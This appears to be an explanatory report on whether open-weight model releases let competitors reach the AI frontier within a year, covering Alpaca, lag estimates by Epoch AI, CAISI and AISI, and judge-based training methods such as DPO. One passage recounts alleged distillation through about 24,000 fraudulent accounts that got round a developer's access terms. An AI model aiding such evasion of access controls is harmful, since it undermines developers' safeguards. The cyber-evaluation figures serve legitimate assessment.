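# Can releasing the weights of a weaker AI model bring competitors to the frontier within a year?

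## What does an open-weight release hand to a competitor?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such models. The published model is often weaker than the best one available, and sometimes weaker than its own developer's best. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for download but kept GPT-5 behind its paid interface. A competitor can train the weaker model further, using a stronger model to grade its answers or to supply answers for it to copy. If that is enough to bring the competitor to the frontier (the highest capability of any publicly known model) within a year, then a developer that publishes its second-best model gives away much of the lead it has from its best one.

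### Weights, training and access

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple units that multiply and add, and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the multipliers in that calculation, and a modern model has billions of them. They start out more or less random, and during training an algorithm measures the error in the model's output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it.

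Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, token by token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to answer requests. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers and uses reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less computing power but more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

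Most people use a model through a chatbot or through software that calls an application programming interface (API). Either way, the model runs on the developer's computers, and users don't get its weights. A model is closed if this is the only way outsiders can use it. Its developer sees the traffic, sets the terms of use, and can block an account or a whole country.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run, study and retrain it on their own machines without going through the developer. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explained in July 2026 that almost any cloud provider can also offer such a model to customers. A competitor can therefore undercut the developer before doing any training. At the time, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, and the cheapest third party charged $0.18 for the same model.

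### What is in the download, and what is missing

The most valuable thing in the file is the result of pre-training. Meta released LLaMA, an early open-weight family, in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that pre-training took 82,432 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip, here Nvidia's A100) for the smallest model, with about 7 billion weights, and 1,022,362 for the largest, with 65 billion. Those figures cover only the final runs. The paper estimates that the full five months of development used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs of the four models used 777. The rest presumably went into trials and failed attempts, which a competitor who downloads the weights also avoids.

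The release also includes the architecture, which is how the model's layers are arranged, because the weights are useless without it. LLaMA used a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, with three published modifications. If the developer releases the model after post-training, the competitor gets the results of both pretraining and post-training.

A developer cannot take back weights it has released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. A licence may forbid particular uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military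 purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Competitors can therefore keep using the weights even if the developer later regrets releasing them.

Very few prominent releases, however, include the training data and code along with the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for those that do. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Without the data and training code, a competitor can modify the model but cannot rebuild it, and learns little about how to make the next one.

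A release also doesn't include computing power, and large models need a lot of it just to run. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more accelerator chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Retraining all the weights takes even more memory. The companies most likely to try it often have the least computing power to spare. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

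Finally, the developer keeps its stronger models. The idea that a weaker one might nonetheless be enough goes back to what happened to LLaMA.

### LLaMA, Alpaca and the Google memo

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced in *Introducing LLaMA* that researchers could apply for the model's weights under a noncommercial licence, and that it would decide each application case by case. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights to the public.

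On 13 March 2023, seventeen days after Meta announced LLaMA, a Stanford group published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started from the smallest LLaMA, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They used 175 human-written instructions and answers to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for similar ones, and got 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Meta's final pre-training run for that model had taken 82,432 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times the 24 used for fine-tuning. At Stanford's hourly price, Meta's run would have cost up to about $340,000.

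The five student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is a striking result for $600, but the test was narrow. It consisted of single requests, many of them for things like e-mails and social media posts, where good phrasing can matter a lot. They also noted that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, and that it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The underlying LLaMA model was also weak at mathematics, which requests for e-mails would hardly reveal. Touvron and colleagues had found that it solved 11% of the problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics questions.

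Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's makers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's observed performance came from LLaMA. He did not expect the work to change the dynamics between companies with a commercial interest in language models.

Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, disagreed. He argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. He didn't say this of every company, as some people remember, and he called Meta the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its architecture for free. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, warning that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023), which identified Sernau as the writer, reported that the memo appeared inside Google in early April. The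 leaked copy includes events up to 15 April, so somebody must have updated it.

Sernau's case rested on reusing pre-training, and on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that reduces the computation needed to do so. The smallest LLaMA contains 4,096-by-4,096 grids of weights, each with nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA leaves such a grid W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the matrix product BA, where B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the grid. One group can add a correction for instruction-following and another can add one for dialogue, and their sum can be a more complex change than any single correction could make. Sernau argued that retraining a giant model from scratch throws all those improvements away.

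Sernau's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. Vicuna, a $300 model built on LLaMA, reached "parity" with Google's Bard chatbot in a test that used GPT-4 to compare the answers, a method Sernau called suspect. When people compared replies from Koala, a $100 model, with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. Both tests measured how much a judge liked a chat reply. Sernau's forecast that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI has not come true so far. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed, but the next four were open.

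### The argument in four premises

Put generally, and with a judge added to the teacher that Alpaca had, the argument runs like this:

1. The release spares the competitor the cost of pre-training.
2. A stronger model is available to the competitor, either as a judge that scores answers or as a teacher whose answers the weaker model copies (the copying is known as distillation).
3. Further training with that model's help closes the gap between the released model and the frontier.
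4. This takes less than a year.

The conclusion needs all four, and they can fail for quite different reasons.

How much a competitor saves on pre-training when a model is released depends on what it would otherwise have used. A university group with no base model of its own saves the full cost. A company that could have downloaded an equally good model elsewhere saves nothing, and a company that has already pre-trained its own gains only if the released model is better. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test for safety called marginal risk, which is how much a release increases the danger beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. By the same reasoning, the tenth good open-weight model matters much less to competition than the first.

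An open-weight release of a weaker model does not include the stronger one, which a competitor usually has to rent despite its owner's objections. OpenAI's terms already barred the use of its models to develop competing ones when the Stanford group made Alpaca, which is one reason the group restricted Alpaca to academic research. The restriction is hard to enforce, and the makers of Vicuna got round it by collecting ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company campaigns for chip export controls,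 which it says such copying undermines. If the account is right, competitors have used a rented model to grade answers as well as to generate training data, and a developer can detect and ban them, though only until they open new accounts. A competitor that uses an open-weight model as the grader cannot be cut off this way, because nobody can recall the released weights.

Most of the dispute is about whether further training closes the gap. Alpaca is weak evidence that it does, for the reasons Hashimoto gave. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger. This suggests that a released base model can be improved more than its first scores indicate, but it also means that more of the frontier developers' advantage now lies in data, methods and computing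 power, which a competitor cannot download.

### A fixed target and a moving one

"Reaching the frontier within a year" can mean reaching the frontier as it stood on the day of release (the fixed target) or the frontier as it stands when the competitor is later measured (the moving target). The one-year claim can be true for one target and false for the other.

F(t) is the frontier's capability t months after the release, and C(t) is the capability of the competitor's best model at that time. The competitor reaches the fixed target, the frontier at release, within a year if C(12) ≥ F(0). It reaches the moving target, the frontier at twelve months, if C(12) ≥ F(12). Because the frontier does not go backwards, a competitor that reaches the moving target has also reached the fixed one, but the reverse doesn't follow. The competitor's lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the competitor's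 current level. At twelve months, any lag of a year or less satisfies the fixed target, while the moving target requires a lag of zero.

A competitor can therefore keep succeeding at the first task without ever accomplishing the second. Suppose its lag stays at four months, the average Epoch AI has measured for the best open-weight models since January 2026. It passes the release-day frontier in month four, but in month twelve it is still four months behind the current frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. SemiAnalysis, which published the Google memo, describes an early case in which Mixtral, an open-weight model released in December 2023, brought open developers nearer to GPT-4 before OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the frontier on. These lags describe the best open-weight models from any source, however, so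 we cannot infer from them alone what a competitor would achieve with one particular weaker release.

The fixed target is also harder to reach when the released model is weaker. A competitor starting from a model three months behind the frontier has to make up three months of other people's progress, and one starting from a model two years behind has far more to make up.

Unlike downloaded weights, a rented teacher model improves whenever its developer ships a new version, which helps a competitor keep up with the advancing frontier. Anthropic says that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But a competitor can't start copying a model until it is available, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. Copying can therefore keep the lag short, but it can hardly eliminate it unless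 the competitor's model overtakes the teacher.

The fixed target matters more to someone who fears that a model of a certain strength could help build a weapon, because the danger begins at that level even if the frontier has since advanced. A company that depends on selling the best model available, or a government that wants its own developers to stay ahead, has more reason to watch the moving target.

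## How many months behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the frontier. The estimates differ because they cover different skills and define catching up differently. Nearly all of them start with an open-weight model's score and look back to the date when the frontier had that score. The claim that competitors can catch up within a year is about how long they take, after a release, to reach the frontier as it stood on release day. That time can be very different from the backward-looking estimate for the same models.

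### Looking back and looking forward

C(t) now stands for the best open-weight score at time t, whoever made the model, and F(t) is still the frontier's score. The lag is t − s, where s is the earliest time at which F(s) ≥ C(t).

The catch-up time is how long open-weight models will take to reach the frontier's current score, which is the smallest u for which C(t + u) ≥ F(t). The fixed target requires u to be no more than twelve months, counted from the day of release. An analyst can compute the lag immediately, but must either wait to measure the catch-up time or extrapolate it.

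The lag and the catch-up time differ because real progress comes in uneven steps. Both would be four months if open-weight progress were an exact copy of frontier progress delayed by four months. If a closed developer releases a much better model tomorrow, the lag hardly changes, because the release doesn't affect when the frontier passed today's open-weight score, but the catch-up time grows because open-weight models have further to go. A short lag can therefore coexist with a wide gap in capability, especially just after a big advance.

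### How long open-weight models took to match GPT-5

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate has the scores needed to calculate both figures for GPT-5.

| Release date | Model | Weights | ECI | Confidence interval |
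|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking (Alibaba) | Open | 145.81 | 142.32–152.99 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 150.00 | 146.38–157.62 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 153.45 | 150.79–161.36 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 148.22 | 145.05–154.59 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | Open | 149.94 | 147.55–157.07 |
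| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 158.22 | 155.43–165.84 |

When OpenAI released GPT-5, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's two-week-old Qwen3. OpenAI's o3 had been the first model to pass Qwen3's score, reaching 147.27 on 16 April 2025, so open-weight models were 113 days, or a little under four months, behind the frontier. At that lag, an open-weight model would have matched GPT-5 by December. The first to match it was Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, 256 days, or about eight and a half months, after GPT-5's release.

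That is still within a year, so open-weight models met the fixed target, but they did not catch up with the frontier as it advanced. GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 6.6 points higher, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, had been available since early March.

Kimi K2.6 appears to have been the first open-weight model to score above 150, but the date is uncertain. GLM-5.1, released thirteen days earlier, fell short by 0.06 points, a difference far too small for the index to resolve. The intervals for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 also overlap heavily, so Kimi K2.5 may have matched GPT-5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release. But Kimi K2.6's true level may be below GPT-5's, in which case catching up took longer than eight and a half months.

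Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier when it came out. This lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro because Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5, so it fell behind only once the frontier moved past its level. Catching up with GPT-5 took over three months longer than the five-month lag because the frontier stayed near 150 from August until mid-November. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to count those extra months too, since it had the best model during them.

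Predicting the next catch-up from these numbers is harder. The best open-weight score rose 5.8 points in the nine months from Qwen3 to Kimi K2.6. At that pace, open-weight models would need another ten months to match GPT-5.5, and would do so around February 2027. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, twelve weeks after GPT-5.5, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it outscored GPT-5.5 on a different set of tests, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, but open-weight models also improve in jumps that a straight line through two scores will miss.

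Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models itself, so the example leaves open how fast a company could get there from somebody else's released weights.

### Who has measured the lag, and how

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. Its first estimate with the index, in October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, though the headline gave the figure as three. To calculate this, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores since January 2023 as two lines and averaged the horizontal distance between them, in months.

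The gap has varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-4, after about 14 months. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open-weight models stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate put open-weight models an average of four months behind the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recomputed every model's ECI each time. It compared models within the same resample, so errors that push both scores the same way largely cancel out. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5%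 of the resamples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

The rule is generous, because an open-weight model can lose in nineteen resamples out of twenty and still count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. Six months is the better figure for this report's question, because a competitor that has only "plausibly" reached the frontier may well not have done so. The vertical gap, which is the difference in score on a given day, doesn't depend on the rule. Epoch AI found that it averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11.

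The rise from three months to four does not establish a trend. Four months is well inside the interval around the October estimate, and Epoch AI averaged over score levels for the first estimate but over days for the second.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is twice the open-weight gap, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Llama 3.1-405B explains part of the difference, because an American model can close the open-weight gap without closing the Chinese one. The rest probably comes from the rule for ties. In the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one ECI point, although many larger differences are statistically insignificant.

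Two government bodies run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the abilities of models released at different times.

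CAISI (2026) used this method on nine benchmarks and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, a score of 1,260. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

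In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models' hacking skills using two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a website. The other is a group of simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

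Epoch AI has since built a cyber version of its index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open-weight model, scored where the closed frontier had been 6–7 months earlier. Mozilla measured progress by the length of task a model can complete and found a gap of 4.4 months.

The newest figures, from Raschka on 3 December 2026, are for individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

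| Source | Measured on | Models and period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best Chinese, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
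| CAISI | Benchmarks in four fields | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and networks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Past scores of closed models | Two models, 3 December 2026 | 93 and 177 days |

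### What makes the figures too low, or too high

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The same spring, CAISI, a government agency, found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Their estimates of how far it trailed the frontier therefore differed by about six months.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for most of that. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. The gap was much wider on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers keep mostly private, where V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them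 based on DeepSeek's results.

GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Zhipu AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

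Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, an index that relies on public benchmarks understates the lag. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a cyber benchmark that CAISI has made public, scoring an estimated 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. Some of these tests also leave more room for a better model to score higher.

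Mathematics tests show almost no gap between open-weight models and the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 98% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, above the 95% that CAISI recorded for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all models on one fixed set is a mistake. Once trailing models get nearly everything right, a test can only show that they have caught up with the models of its era.

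The lag also depends on the skill. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a furniture-assembly test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test checks whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA products. The sources disagree on whether the gap in cyber is larger or smaller than usual. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer lag on cyber than in general. They used different tests and looked at different models, so both may be right.

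Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model that is close to the frontier in general but far behind in one field, cyberattacks. Flanders-China reported that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then reported joint tests by the UK and US government institutes. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, and the strongest models reached 28.5. The lag on cyber tasks is therefore the one to use when assessing the risk of cyberattacks, and the general lag is little help.

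Lags between public releases don't show how far apart the companies are internally. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so the true frontier may be ahead of the measured one. But open-weight developers have unreleased models too, and a competitor's next model may be nearly finished when an analyst measures its latest release.

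Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Epoch AI warned in October 2025 that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because it did not yet have enough results to score recent models such as gpt-oss-120b. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu AI recommends. A competitor with a year to work on a model would fix such details of the set-up, so the model could eventually perform better than these first tests suggest.

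Finally, the indexes themselves change. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. When it wrote about Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.60 and o3 had 146.76, so no Chinese model had matched o3 eight months after its release. In the May 2026 table, the same two models have 146.46 and 147.27, although nobody had retrained either one. The difference is now less than one point, which counts as a tie under Epoch AI's own rule for the Chinese comparison. Artificial Analysis also changed its index in late 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added.

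### Is the lag getting shorter?

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has shrunk since GPT-4. They took about 14 months to catch that model, and all the general estimates for 2026 are much shorter. On cyber, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but these models are from different developers and only weeks apart.

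The trend since 2025 is much less clear, and forecasts of complete convergence have fared badly. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December, but Dborin had little confidence in that forecast. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months, and he noted that much of the improvement had come from coding. On 3 December, Raschka's leading open-weight model was still 93 days behind.

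Kimi K3 prompted bolder claims in the summer. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up", and that the model had overturned the conventional view of a lag of six to eight months. Flanders-China's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks. Only very recent models ranked above Kimi K3, which can make it seem only weeks behind, but a model can rank high on one composite score and still be far behind on harder tests, as the cyber results showed. The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

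He added that although the number of months had fallen, "the months are denser now", and ECI scores support this. The frontier gained about 4 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and about 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Three months of frontier progress therefore amounted to less than one point in the earlier period and almost three in the later one, assuming a point means roughly the same at both ends of the scale.

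Cyber skills have improved even more abruptly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps, so their size did not affect its four-month lag. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

Artificial Analysis's scores from late November show a similarly wide gap. Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also relayed a forecast that restrictions on chips and copying could stretch the lag to nine months. The 93-day lag that Raschka measured about a week later is compatible with the 18-point gap, because it counts the time since the frontier was at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level, not how far the frontier has risen since. For the one-year claim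 to hold for the frontier of November 2026, open-weight developers would have to make up all 18 points within a year to reach Claude Fable 5.2's level.

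## How does a stronger model train a weaker one by judging it?

A competitor trying to make up those points with a judge's help repeats a short loop many thousands of times. The weaker model, here called the learner, writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores or compares them. The competitor then updates the learner's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and moves on to another prompt. The competitor needs only the judge's verdicts, so it can use a model that is available only for rent.

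### The loop in one experiment

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Their learner was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and one of their two training sets held about 20,000 medical prompts. The learner wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The answers differed because the learner picked each token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini graded each answer between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm used the grades to update the learner's weights.

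An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each token in it. The algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter that product, then adjusts the weights to raise it for answers with good grades and lower it for answers with bad ones. Algorithms of this type also stop adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction within a step, so one lucky grade can't change the model much.

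The loop can only strengthen what the learner already does occasionally. If the learner solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one solution for the judge to pick out. At one time in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%, so nearly all the answers the judge grades are wrong.

### Why judging can be easier than answering

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung et al., 2025) points out that anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, but solving a hard one can take an expert a long time. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to do. A writer has to find a good text among an enormous number of possible ones, while a judge only has to rank the few it is given.

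*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure this. G is the average quality of a single answer from a model, and V(N) is the average quality of the answer the model picks as the best of N of its own. If V(N) − G is above zero for some N, the model has a generation-verification gap, meaning it can choose better answers than it typically writes.

They tested this on short fiction with two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Each model compared its own stories in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the picks with other stories written for the same prompt. The picks won more than half the time even when the model had only two stories to choose from. Their win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for the larger model. Fiction provides weaker evidence, though, because the test treated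 GPT-5.2's judgments as correct, and GPT-5.2 has its own biases.

The judge therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the learner. A stronger judge is still useful because it should notice finer differences and catch errors that the learner can't recognise. But a competitor that lost access to every closed model could still run the training loop with a weaker judge or a frozen copy of its own model.

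### Why grading differs from copying

Alpaca learned by copying finished answers, token by token. A model trained this way practises only on text that a better model wrote. When it later answers by itself, each new token follows its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, and it has had no practice at continuing from them. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe how an early error can cascade, taking the model further and further from anything it saw in training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias, which is the usual term.

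When a stronger model grades a weaker one, the weaker model trains on its own answers, and the grades show which of its habits lead to bad ones. But each grade carries very little information. Copying a 500-token answer gives the weaker model 500 targets, while grading an answer of that length gives it a single number. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares copying to watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice will rarely see. Reinforcement learning, which trains on grades, is more like playing without a coach and hearing only whether you won.

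Copying can also teach the learner a fact or technique it would never have found by chance, which grading can't do. The two therefore work well in sequence, with copying first. Agarwal and colleagues started with learners already fine-tuned on example answers, because a judge can't help a learner much when all its answers are hopeless.

When the stronger model grades answers instead of writing them for the learner to copy, the learner has to write every answer itself, on the competitor's own chips. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that this writing takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers can't replace it.

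### Pairwise preferences

The easiest thing to ask a judge is which of two answers is better. To learn from such choices, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

σ is the same logistic function that CAISI uses to relate a model's ability to a task's difficulty. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

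Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on these choices without ever estimating the scores. They began with the usual aim of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn high scores while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. The model that does this best gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this means that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Since only differences in score matter, the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that training can reduce directly:

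L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)] )

Here y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing answer, π is the probability the learner currently assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigns to it. Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.626.

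Training gives the most weight to pairs that the weaker model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model could degenerate.

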